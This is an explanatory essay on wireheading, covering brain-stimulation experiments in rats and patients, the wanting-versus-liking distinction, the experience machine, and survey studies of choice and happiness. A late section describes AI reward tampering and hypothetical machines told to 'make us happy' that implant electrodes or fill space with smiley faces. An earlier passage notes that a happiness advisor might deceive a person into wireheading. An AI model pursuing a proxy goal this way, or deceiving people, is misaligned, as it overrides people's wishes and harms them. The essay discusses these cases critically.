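In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, were trying to put electrodes into a part of the rat's midbrain that controls sleep. In one rat the electrode missed and landed in a different nerve pathway. According to Olds's 1956 magazine article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the rat kept returning to a corner of a box where the experimenters gave its brain a mild shock. They could steer it to almost any spot by rewarding each step with a shock. After 24 hours without food, it learned to run to a point halfway along one arm of a T-shaped platform, where it got its shock, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food at the end.

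*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes later experiments in which rats could stimulate themselves by stepping on a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in a rewarding area, they stepped on it 200 to 7,000 times an hour. They would cross a grid that shocked their feet to get to another pedal, and they tolerated far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate for food.

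Whether the rats ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times when it had access to the lever for one hour a day, and 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24.

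### What patients reported

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, tried the same thing with human patients. In one experiment, published in 1963, his group put electrodes into eight parts of a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button, then kept changing which electrode each one activated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear case of mind control. A separate paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (Heath, 1963), describes two patients who stimulated some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. The button that one of them pressed most made him irritable, but he kept pressing it because it seemed to bring him close to a memory he could never quite recover.

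Others did report pleasure. A young man known as B-19, whose case Heath published in 1972, described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and pleaded for a few more presses whenever someone took the device away. Heath was using the stimulation in a now notorious attempt to change the man's sexual orientation. But the effects were less spectacular than their reputation. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath reported some sexual arousal in 54 patients, but never an orgasm. Other doctors, who stimulated the same region to treat pain, found that a stronger current could bring wellbeing and relaxation, though according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* it could also cause flushing and nausea.

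*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most alarming case. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and stimulating it gave her erotic sensations. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she used the device all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic sore. She sometimes begged others to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back. In the last two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and did almost nothing.

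This woman hardly seems very happy, and her case isn't typical. Heath told interviewers that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they feel good. But he had an interest in defending his methods, and his patients were few and mostly ill, so we can't tell from these cases how a healthy person would respond. In a more recent study, *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, a man with an electrode in his amygdala laughed and said he "could do this all day". That is better evidence of pleasure than any number of presses, but the session was short, so we can't tell from it what a year of stimulation would be like.

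### Wanting and liking

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) argues that a rat that presses a pedal 7,000 times an hour may not be enjoying itself much, despite appearances. He distinguishes "liking", the pleasure that a reward gives, from "wanting", a pull towards the reward and anything associated with it. The two normally occur together, but wanting depends on a large and robust brain system that uses the chemical dopamine, while liking depends on a much smaller and more fragile one.

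Olds's electrodes mostly seem to have affected wanting. When experimenters turned on similar electrodes without making the rats work for it, the rats suddenly started eating, drinking or mating. If the current had satisfied them, they should have lost interest in these things. Berridge describes two human patients who reacted similarly. When doctors first switched on one woman's electrode, she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. The other patient, a man in Cologne, announced that he had never visited the cathedral, and went the next day.

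Researchers can study liking in rats by putting sugar solution in their mouths and watching their faces. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when something tastes good, and *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains that this is now a common measure of pleasure. Injecting opioids and certain other chemicals into "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain, can double or triple these reactions, but dopamine never does. Outside the hotspots, the same injections can make a rat want food intensely without liking it any more, and sometimes while liking it less.

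A rat can even want something it has only ever found disgusting. In one experiment, rats learned to shrink from a metal lever that appeared shortly before they got a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again. Berridge also cites cocaine addicts who worked for doses too small to feel.

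Compulsive self-stimulation is therefore poor evidence of great pleasure. An advisor that judged happiness by what people pursue would have recommended the electrode to the woman with the sore finger, whereas one that correctly forecast how she would feel might well have advised against it. But Berridge's distinction doesn't show that wireheading is impossible. Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, accepts that the early experiments may have stimulated desire instead of pleasure, but thinks we could probably work out how to stimulate pleasure. The hotspots suggest where to start. This may be difficult because the hotspots seem to work only together. If experimenters suppress one while stimulating another, the extra liking disappears. So far, they have also only amplified rats' pleasure in sugar, not produced bliss without any cause.

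### The dilemma, step by step

Suppose engineers solve these problems. The argument that a happiness advisor must then recommend wireheading is short:

1. The advisor recommends whichever available option will give the person the most felt happiness.
2. Direct stimulation is available.
3. It would give her more felt happiness than anything else available.
4. So the advisor recommends it.

If the advisor refuses to recommend brain stimulation, then either it isn't available, or it wouldn't make her happiest, or something besides felt happiness is guiding the advisor. The first two are claims about technology and the brain. A pure happiness advisor could make either, but it would have to change its advice as soon as the facts changed.

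At present, the facts favour refusing wireheading, because no surgeon offers lifelong bliss and a crude version can go very badly, as it did for the woman with the thalamic electrode. To see what would have to change, suppose another woman has forty years left and would spend them at a happiness of 6, where 0 is neutral. The advisor maximises her total happiness.

| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Ordinary life at 6 for forty years | 240 |
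| Stimulation at 10 for forty years | 400 |
| Stimulation at 10, but she dies after twenty years | 200 |
| Stimulation that starts at 10 and fades by 5 percent each year, for forty years | 174 |
| The same fading stimulation for ten years, then ordinary life for thirty | 260 |

Losing years of life can outweigh the extra pleasure. If she forgot to eat and died after twenty years, the advisor would tell her to leave the electrode alone. But stimulation might be much better than a 10, and at 100, less than three years of it would outweigh her ordinary life. She might also pay someone to feed her. Kaufman imagines wireheading as a kind of retirement for rich people, who save up for care and then plug in.

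Habituation is a reason to refuse wireheading altogether only if she can't stop. If the pleasure fades and she never stops, ordinary life is better. But if she can stop, the advisor should recommend ten years of stimulation and then a return to ordinary life, because after ten years the pleasure would fall below 6, the level of ordinary life.

Dependence matters here because wanting can outlast liking. After ten years she might feel only a 5.9 and still be unable to give up the electrode. The advisor should tell her never to start if it foresees this, but to go ahead if it foresees that a surgeon will remove the electrode on schedule and that she will return to her old life unharmed. Either way, it does not treat dependence as bad in itself.

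Olds's rats pressed the lever at the same rate for months, which shows only that their wanting was steady, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that the pleasure wouldn't fade. Still, it would be rash to rely on habituation or dependence as a permanent objection, because both are facts about present brains and methods. Someone who would still object to a perfectly safe electrode whose pleasure never faded can't be objecting for the sake of felt happiness.

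### Why the earring never recommends a drug

The earring in Scott Alexander's story advises its wearer about her work, bedtime and breakfast, but the story mentions no drug or electrode, so the earring looks like a happiness advisor that escapes the dilemma.

The earring may have nothing better to offer. Til Iosophrang has treasure vaults and priests, and perhaps wine and poppies, but apparently no neurosurgeons. The pleasures of opium fade and it is hard to give up, so a long life with a family could easily bring more happiness. This explanation leaves the earring's rule as Alexander states it, and fits his remark that the earring doesn't always give the best advice possible. Its weakness is that the earring might have been able to find a more direct route to pleasure, since it can eventually direct every muscle in the wearer's body and her brain changes dramatically as she uses it. But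 Alexander doesn't say that it can cause pleasure by itself.

Alternatively, the earring's idea of happiness may be subtler than pleasure. Perhaps the contentment of a woman eating with her children is a different kind of feeling from anything an electrode produces. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* distinguishes two relevant views. On the "bolt-on" view, music, drinking and sport are all pleasant because the same pleasure circuit adds something to each experience. On the "dissimilarity" view, there is no such common circuit. According to the paper, research so far favours something like the bolt-on view.

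If that is right, an electrode could make the family breakfast more pleasant by stimulating the same circuit, and the earring should recommend both the breakfast and the electrode. If the dissimilarity view is right, engineers would need a more complicated device for family breakfasts than for orgasms, but it could still produce the feeling without the family. A device might also make her judge her life satisfying, so measuring happiness by life satisfaction doesn't help much either, unless that judgement has to be true of her actual life.

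The remaining possibility is that the earring serves the wearer's considered wishes, meaning what she would want if she thought carefully. Most people want work and families, so it gives them those. One commenter on *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* describes it in much this way. This most naturally explains how the wearers' lives look from outside, but it requires the earring to follow a different rule from the one Alexander gives it. It also makes it harder to explain why the wearers' brains have wasted away, since hardly anyone would want that on reflection, and it fits badly with the line about doing bad work and spending the day in bed.

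The miserable painter would be a good test, because on reflection she wants to paint but would feel happier as an accountant. The story includes no wearer like her, though. Limited options are probably the best explanation for the earring's advice, since they explain it without changing the rule. This is also the least comforting explanation, because it implies that the earring would stop recommending a good breakfast if someone in the city invented something more pleasant.

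### The joy of discovery in a pill

Many people would refuse safe and permanent bliss, and some can explain why. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. When Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them, Stock answered that they would be far more fun than real science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take one for that reason.

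He accepts that he values happiness, but argues that an action can result in happiness without happiness being the only reason for it. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, he feels less pain, but he may have taken it mainly to finish the post. To show that happiness is all we value, someone would have to show that it is the only result we ever care about, which is much harder than showing that it is usually one of the results.

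Yudkowsky also doesn't value discoveries or art that never reach anyone, such as beautiful pictures made by a screensaver in a closed room. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. The pill supplies only the enjoyment, like Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which gives its user the illusion of a good life. Yudkowsky adds that he wouldn't enter such an illusion even if he could take another pill to forget that it was one.

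One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that if he values discovery for its own sake and other people don't, valuing it must make him happy. This reply makes happiness the reason for everything by definition. But then "happiness" no longer means a feeling, and an advisor that maximised it would tell Yudkowsky to refuse the pill. Another commenter doubted that the pill could work, because the mind would look for the achievement and not find one. That is a better objection to Stock, but Yudkowsky doesn't need it because he refuses even a pill that works.

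For Yudkowsky, "better for you if you take the pill" fails the test of a recognisable reason. He accepts the forecast but doesn't see it as a reason to take the pill, like the hospice nurse who agreed she would be happier selling insurance. Unlike Arneson's pill, which changes what a person wants, Stock's would leave him still wanting to discover something, so he can't expect to agree with the advice later.

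### Accepting the electrode

A hedonist can accept that a perfect electrode would be best for her. The forum post *Not maximizing your own happiness is a fallacy* describes a machine that would give someone the greatest possible pleasure forever, in exchange for a billion innocent lives. It claims that nobody with her best interests at heart could advise her to refuse, and adds that she would feel no guilt once inside.

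Readers disliked the post, and its example doesn't support hedonism. Even if the machine were best for the person inside it, she would have an overwhelming reason not to kill a billion people. The lack of guilt proves as little as a lack of regret after taking Arneson's pill would.

Without the killings, the hedonist has a better case. Kaufman suggests that we may look down on pleasure from drugs only because drugs usually harm people's lives, not because the pleasure itself is worth less. Our disgust at electrodes might then be a sensible reaction to heroin that we wrongly apply to something harmless. This could explain a vague unease, but it doesn't explain Yudkowsky's refusal, because he isn't worried that the pill will harm him. He objects that the discovery would be missing, and he is right that it would be.

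The hedonist can also argue in small steps. Suppose a safe treatment makes a woman slightly more cheerful and changes nothing else. She would probably accept it, and then probably accept a little more. If every step looks like an improvement, it seems neurotic to refuse the last one just because it is called wireheading. But the steps may differ in more than pleasure. One might make her give up on finishing her book, and a later one might make her stop answering when her sister calls. She could welcome the early steps and refuse those, even if she can't say exactly where the trouble starts. If the treatment never made her lose interest in anything or anyone, it would be much less obvious why she should stop, and many people who reject wireheading might not object to such a treatment.

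### Making people happy against their will

Kaufman worries most about people who refuse. He imagines a society in which most people save for fifteen years and have the operation at thirty, while a few want to stay as they are. If only happiness matters, forcing the operation on them could be right, because years of bliss would outweigh the brief horror. Kaufman finds this repellent and wonders whether we should satisfy people's preferences instead.

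Kaufman also has trouble with preferences. A small child may strongly want a glowing coal, but a parent obviously shouldn't hand it over. A fetus too young to prefer anything can still suffer later if its mother drinks heavily. Counting future preferences doesn't protect the holdouts, since they might desperately want to keep the electrode once they had it. He doesn't resolve the conflict, but he leans towards happiness and suspects that his intuitions may be at fault where they clash with it.

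The case of the child and the coal shows that current preferences aren't all that matters. But the child doesn't understand that coals burn, while a holdout may fully understand the operation. The parent can also expect the child to see the reason later, since it appeals to something the child already cares about, avoiding pain.

A happiness advisor only gives advice, so it can't force anyone to be wireheaded. But if it chooses its words by their effect on happiness, it will lie when a lie makes the person happier. If someone would refuse an honest recommendation to visit a wireheading clinic, the advisor could tell him that the clinic was offering free eye tests. Being tricked might not be much better for him than being forced. An advisor that had to be honest could only describe the bliss accurately and let him say no.

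### Wireheading that keeps people functioning

Much of the horror of wireheading comes from imagining somebody lying in bed with a wire in her head. *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay on the blog Qualia Computing, tries to design a better version. It distinguishes fast euphoria, which people get from stimulants, exercise or anticipation; slow euphoria, from opioids, massage or hugging someone they love; and spiritual euphoria, from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs. Ordinary drugs fail because each dose works less well than the last and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. The essay claims that electrodes avoid both problems, but that people who use them may neglect everything else.

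Its solution is to change the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria makes that kind temporarily harder to feel and the next kind easier. Two imaginary people, Leona and Link, wake up full of energy and work hard, become wildly creative in the afternoon, and relax deeply at night. They never feel bad, but they don't feel compelled to stay in one state either, so they can keep their friends and their jobs.

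Nobody knows how to do this, and the essay predicts that it would take billions of dollars and a great deal of genetic engineering. If it worked, Leona and Link would avoid the early death and dependence that count against cruder methods, so a happiness advisor could recommend it more readily. But the advisor would care about their jobs and friends only as a way of keeping them happy. If a woman would be slightly happier staying in bed with a nurse to look after her, the advisor would recommend that she do so. The essay also argues for keeping people productive because they might otherwise be outcompeted by others who don't care about feelings. An advisor devoted to one person's happiness would consider this risk to society's future only so far as it affected her.

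The proposal also partly answers Yudkowsky. Link might make real discoveries in the afternoon and enjoy them, but he would feel just as wonderful when his experiment failed, so his joy would no longer have much to do with what he had discovered.

### Machines told to make people happy

People often also use "wireheading" for an AI agent tampering with its own reward, which is a different problem. Such an agent raises the score it is meant to earn, which doesn't require anyone to feel anything, whereas a happiness advisor raises the happiness of the person it advises.

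In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building intelligent machines to want human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly bad version of his idea, because a machine clever enough to do that could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

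In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answered that the machine might be able to tell the difference and still ignore it. It would pursue whatever its training had taught it to count as happiness, and many rules fit the same photographs. One rule might count only happy people, while another also counted anything with the right shape. The rules would agree on every training example and differ only when the machine could make things that nobody had photographed. Hibbard has a fair point that better training examples would exclude the smiley faces, but someone has to think of those examples, or of some way to make the machine generalise as we would.

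Even if Hibbard is right and the machine recognises real human happiness without error, it may produce that happiness in a way its designers didn't intend. In an example from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), designers tell a machine to "make us happy", and it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of everyone's brains. The machine may understand that they meant something else, but its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant. Bostrom goes on to imagine it copying people's minds into computers and replaying the same minute of ecstasy for ever.

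Yudkowsky's smiling faces contain no happiness, so they fail by Hibbard's standard. If Bostrom's electrodes produce liking as well as wanting, they fully meet the standard the designers gave. Recognizing happiness more accurately would prevent the faces, but it would only increase the machine's confidence that the electrodes were working.

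## How far people choose what they expect to make them happiest

Economists who use happiness surveys to work out what people want often assume that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest, for example when deciding whether a better salary is worth losing sleep for. If that were so, an advisor who aimed at happiness would only be helping people get what they already wanted. Researchers who tested the assumption found that it usually held, but that it failed most often in decisions people consider important.

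### Sleep or sixty thousand dollars

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. They used 13 scenarios, each with two options. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night with a nearly identical job that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. For each scenario they saw, most people said which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

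The two answers matched 83 percent of the time. When they didn't, the mismatches mostly went in one direction.

| Choice between A and B | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more money (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more money (telephone) | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more money (students) | 23% | 1% |
| Interesting internship or one that helps a career (students) | 35% | 3% |
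| Sociable college or selective one (students) | 22% | 3% |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare (students) | 12% | 5% |
| Concert or duty (Denver) | 7% | 12% |
| Apple or orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

The student figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favored money more in their choices than in their forecasts of happiness. Careless answers probably wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern. Near-ties between the options don't explain it either, because most students said they would "definitely" or "probably" choose one of them.

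The researchers included the choice between an apple and an orange as a check, since hardly anything except enjoyment depends on which fruit you eat. Mismatches between what students would choose and what they expected to make them happier almost disappeared there. The researchers based four other scenarios, including the internship and the college, on the decisions students had listed as their most important. Only 62 percent of students would choose the internship they expected to make them happier. The earring in Scott Alexander's story starts by advising on major decisions and only later advises on breakfast, but people would probably have found the breakfast advice easiest to accept.

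Asking the same person both what they would choose and what would make them happier may exaggerate the difference by suggesting that the answers ought to differ. When Benjamin and colleagues put only one question to each person, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. In Denver, conflicting answers were less common when the question was about life satisfaction (11 percent) than when it was about happiness (17 percent). This fits the suggestion that people judge their lives partly by whether they are getting what they want.

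### What else they wanted

The students also compared the options on eleven other things, including their family's happiness, their health, their social life, their control over their lives, their social status and their sense of purpose. The researchers then estimated how much each of these counted when they chose. Leaving out the smaller terms, the result was

choice ≈ 0.46 × own happiness + 0.12 × purpose + 0.08 × control + 0.08 × family's happiness + 0.06 × status

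Choice was rated on a six-point scale and everything else on a seven-point scale. One extra point of happiness carried about as much weight as four extra points of purpose. For the internship, though, happiness had a weight of only 0.27, against 0.21 for the family's happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status. A student who expected to be one point happier in the interesting internship might still turn it down if the other internship was one point better for both her family's happiness and her sense of purpose.

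Happiness was still the best single predictor. On its own it explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, while the other eleven together explained 21 percent. All twelve explained 41 percent, only slightly more than happiness alone, partly because what is good for a person's family or sense of purpose usually makes her happier too. The exact weights are uncertain. Students gave more weight to whatever came earlier in the list, and Benjamin and colleagues think that influences they didn't measure probably make happiness look more important than it is.

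Only 7 percent of the students said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake, although 23 percent thought they would regret it. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or a brief pleasure against a long career. The career explanation may not involve an aim other than happiness, because a student could put up with a dull summer to be happier at forty.

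Some of the conflicts look more like temptation. In Denver, more people chose the concert while expecting duty to make them happier than chose duty while expecting the concert to. In the surveys that asked, people said 28 percent of the time that they would want themselves to make a different choice from the one they expected to make. But excluding those answers did not change the main results.

Answers to a few trial questions at the end of one survey are harder to explain by temptation or by happiness later in life. One question asked students to compare a world where women had gained wider political and economic freedoms with one where they hadn't. Among the students who chose the world they expected to be less happy in, more than half chose the one with the freedoms.

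### Doctors ranking hospitals

Accepting an imaginary salary has no consequences, so the same economists looked for a real decision to study. Most graduates of American medical schools spend three to seven years as residents, training in a specialty. To get a place, students rank the programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the applicants, and a national system matches the two. The system gives almost every student good reason to rank programmes honestly, and students usually think about their rankings for months.

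A marginal rate of substitution is how much of one thing a person would give up to get a little more of another. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after the deadline for submitting their rankings of residency programmes, but before anyone knew the results. Each student listed their top four programmes in order, then rated each one from 1 to 100 on how happy they expected to be there, how satisfied they expected to be, where it would put them between the worst and best possible life, and nine features such as prestige and social life.

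The researchers used a standard model of choice, in which the probability that a student ranks programme A above programme B is

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = Σ βⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ) / 100

Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two programmes' ratings on feature *j*, and βⱼ is the weight of that feature. The researchers estimated the weights twice, first from the rankings students submitted and then from how happy the students expected to be during each residency.

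| Feature | Weight in choice | Weight in expected happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Desirability for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Location | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 |

If two programmes differ only by 20 points of prestige, in the model a student has a 62 percent chance of preferring the more prestigious one, but only a 50 percent chance of expecting to be happier there. Students' choices imply that they would give up 20 points of social life for 10 points of career prospects, even though giving up even three would lower their expected happiness. An advisor that maximised their happiness as residents would recommend friendlier, less prestigious hospitals to some of them.

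The students might have been accepting a few unhappy years in return for a happier career. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked how happy they expected to be in their first ten years of work, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. They combined these ratings with the one for the residency itself in whatever way best predicted the students' choices. Prestige and the partner's wishes still had weights of only 0.3 each in this combined measure, far below their weights in the choices. Students could only guess how a residency would affect their retirement, and most gave the programmes they compared the same rating for happiness in retirement. But judging by these guesses, happiness later in life doesn't explain most of the difference in weights.

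Even so, when students expected to be happier at one of two programmes, they ranked that one higher 71 percent of the time. The two rankings could agree this often even with very different weights, because a programme that is better in nearly every way will come first whatever the weights are. The weights matter when a student has to give up one thing for another, which is when she is most likely to want advice.

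Fewer than one in five of the invited students completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. Some may also have talked themselves into expecting to be happy at their first choice, since they had just submitted their rankings. That would make their forecasts match their choices more closely, so the true difference between the two may be larger.

### When deciding feels bad

Choices are also imperfect evidence of what is good for someone, because people may have feelings about making them. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to receive all of it, but can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. Her choices can't reveal what she would most like to happen, because even if she were asked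 whether she'd like somebody else to give her everything, saying yes would make her responsible for the result.

Bernheim and colleagues (revised 2025) ran an online experiment about dividing money between two people. Sometimes the participant chose the division, sometimes a computer did, and sometimes the participant could quietly avoid deciding. For each possible outcome, participants reported what they expected to feel, such as guilt or satisfaction with the money. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then used these weights to compare the same division when a participant chose it and when the computer did.

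By this measure, participants were better off with any division if the computer had chosen it without revealing the alternative. The difference was larger for less equal divisions. Someone who always shares fairly may therefore be better off if a computer assigns her the larger amount, even though she would never take it herself. Merely knowing that a more profitable option existed also made participants worse off.

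Other feelings still helped predict people's choices after the researchers had taken into account how happy or satisfied people said they would be. Guilt is a feeling, so even someone who cared only about her own experience might give it more weight when she chooses than when she rates her happiness. An advisor that maximised that rating would then be wrong about which experience she preferred.

The method still relies on choices to determine how much each feeling matters. The researchers found that the weights were similar across the kinds of decision they studied, but participants made no choice when the computer divided the money, so the weights for that case have to come from other decisions. A happiness advisor also couldn't divide the money for Norma, as the computer could. If the advisor told her to keep all of it, she would still have to take it from her friend herself.

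### Nozick's machine, forwards and backwards

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a much more extreme test. His experience machine can give someone any experience she wants, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. In a later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly aliens run the machine, and she enters it for life and forgets having entered. If only the quality of her experience mattered, she should accept. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers concluded that hedonism must be false.

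Most people refuse to connect to Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's original scenario (84 percent) preferred reality. In a study by Hindriks and Douven (2018), which used a shorter version, 71 percent did. Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill instead of the machine, to test whether the idea of being connected to a machine put them off.

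People's reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine don't always concern reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 percent gave reasons such as that it would be depressing to come out every two years, as Nozick's original version required. A hedonist could share that worry, because it is about happiness. Guido Löhr found similar misreadings of the story in the answers of 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the other people who did.

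But people who understand Nozick's story may still refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the offer. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. In Nozick's version, attachment to one's current life and a preference for reality both lead people to refuse, but in the reversed version they favour different answers.

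| What matters to the person | Offered the machine | Told they are already in it |
|---|---|---|
| Living in reality | Refuses | Leaves |
| Keeping the life they know | Refuses | Stays |
| Pleasant experience only | Enters | Chooses whichever life is pleasanter |

De Brigard asked 72 students to imagine that they were already living in the machine, and gave them different descriptions of their real lives. Only 13 percent of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison wanted to leave, compared with 54 percent of those told nothing about their real lives and 50 percent of those told that they were rich artists in Monaco. We can't learn much from the prison result, because anyone who wanted a pleasant life would stay. The Monaco result is more surprising, since half of that group turned down a real and luxurious life.

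These groups had only about 24 students each. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know, whereas in Nozick's version it is less clear what happens to your relationships. Basil Smith's own experiments suggest that this difference made attachment to the status quo look stronger than it is. Such attachment also isn't always a bias, since a man might refuse Monaco because he would never see his daughter again.

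Weijers tried to remove this attachment by asking people about a stranger called Boris. In one version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was more familiar to him. In an early test of that version, 75 of 124 students (60 percent) thought he should connect to the machine permanently. When the machine would be new to Boris, 45 of 93 (48 percent) thought so. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. Weijers concluded that his fairest version gave no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

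The Boris question is closer to a happiness advisor's task than Nozick's question is, because it asks what someone else should do. People may be more willing to recommend the machine to a stranger because they can judge his interests more calmly, or because they ignore the friends and plans he would leave behind. The figures fit both explanations.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that attachment to the status quo and dislike of risk may explain people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. If he is right, this reluctance is poor evidence that reality matters in itself. It would still be evidence that people don't simply choose the happiest life on offer, because someone who chooses a familiar life over a happier one is not maximising happiness.

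### People who forecast badly

People who turn down the happier option may not know that it is the happier one. In an experiment reported in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson, 2009), women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile of him, while others saw only how much a woman they did not know had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were roughly half as large as the first group's, yet about three quarters of the women thought the photograph and profile would be the better guide.

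A happiness advisor could therefore improve on people's guesses by asking others who had tried the same thing. But the evidence for this comes from speed dates, which last only a few minutes, and from women who were probably similar in age and taste. A monk's report on monastic life is less useful to someone who isn't sure he would become the kind of person who enjoys it. The women also distrusted the better evidence, so even an advisor with excellent forecasts may have trouble persuading people to use them.

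Steven Levitt studied larger decisions in *Heads or Tails* (2021). People who couldn't decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, used a website that tossed a coin for them. The site recorded more than 20,000 tosses. Among people facing important decisions, those whose toss came up for change were more likely to make the change, and six months later they were happier on average than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about changing their lives.

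Because the coin was random, comparing heads with tails is fairer than comparing people who left their jobs with people who stayed. Working out the effect of the change itself takes another step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads raises the share of people who make a change from 40 to 60 percent and raises average happiness by 0.2 points. If the coin affects happiness only by affecting what people do, then the change made a difference of

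0.2 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 1 point

for the people whom the coin swayed. The result tells us nothing about people who would have left, or stayed, whatever the coin said. The calculation would also be wrong if seeing heads made people feel better in some other way, for instance by making them feel that fate approved. The participants volunteered, reported their own happiness and didn't all answer the later surveys. Above all, they were undecided. If a man has never thought of leaving his wife, the study gives him no reason to start.

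Levitt's result also doesn't show why people had hesitated. Some may have overestimated how unhappy the change would make them. Others may have known they would be happier in a new city but stayed because of an elderly parent. An advisor should advise these two groups differently, but they look the same in a study that records only what people did and how they felt afterwards.

### When a correct forecast is not enough

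To tell whether people pass up happiness because they forecast it badly or because they have other aims, researchers need to know what people expected when they chose. A student who chooses a prestigious hospital because she wrongly believes it will make her happiest needs a better forecast. If she expects to be happier elsewhere and still chooses the prestigious hospital, a mistaken forecast can't explain why she chose against her own expectation. The surveys by Benjamin and colleagues are therefore better evidence of other aims than a study of how people's decisions turned out.

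Both can affect the same decision. Let *b* be the option that would really make someone happiest, *p* the one she predicts will, and *c* the one she chooses. The happiness she misses is

H(b) − H(c) = [H(b) − H(p)] + [H(p) − H(c)]

The first bracket is the happiness she loses through errors in her forecast, and the second is what she loses by not acting on it. For example, a teacher at a village school has a happiness of 58. She rightly thinks that she would be at 64 in a museum job, but stays because her pupils need her. She hasn't realised that she would be at 70 in a garden centre. By staying, she loses 12 points, 6 because of her mistake and 6 that she gives up knowingly.

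A happiness advisor would give her a forecast for the garden centre. If she is willing to give up at most 10 points of happiness for her pupils, the forecast will change her mind, because she had thought she would lose only 6 by staying. If she is willing to give up 15, she will stay. The forecast is useful to her in both cases, because she learns how much happiness she would give up by staying. But in the second case, "take the job at the garden centre" is bad advice by her own standards, even though the forecast is right.

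She would still recognise the extra happiness as a reason to leave, but not a strong enough one. The hospice nurse who thought that being happier in insurance was irrelevant to what she should do is probably unusual, since happiness carried more weight than anything else the students rated. So the advisor usually gives people a reason they can recognise, but it is wrong to treat that reason as decisive every time.

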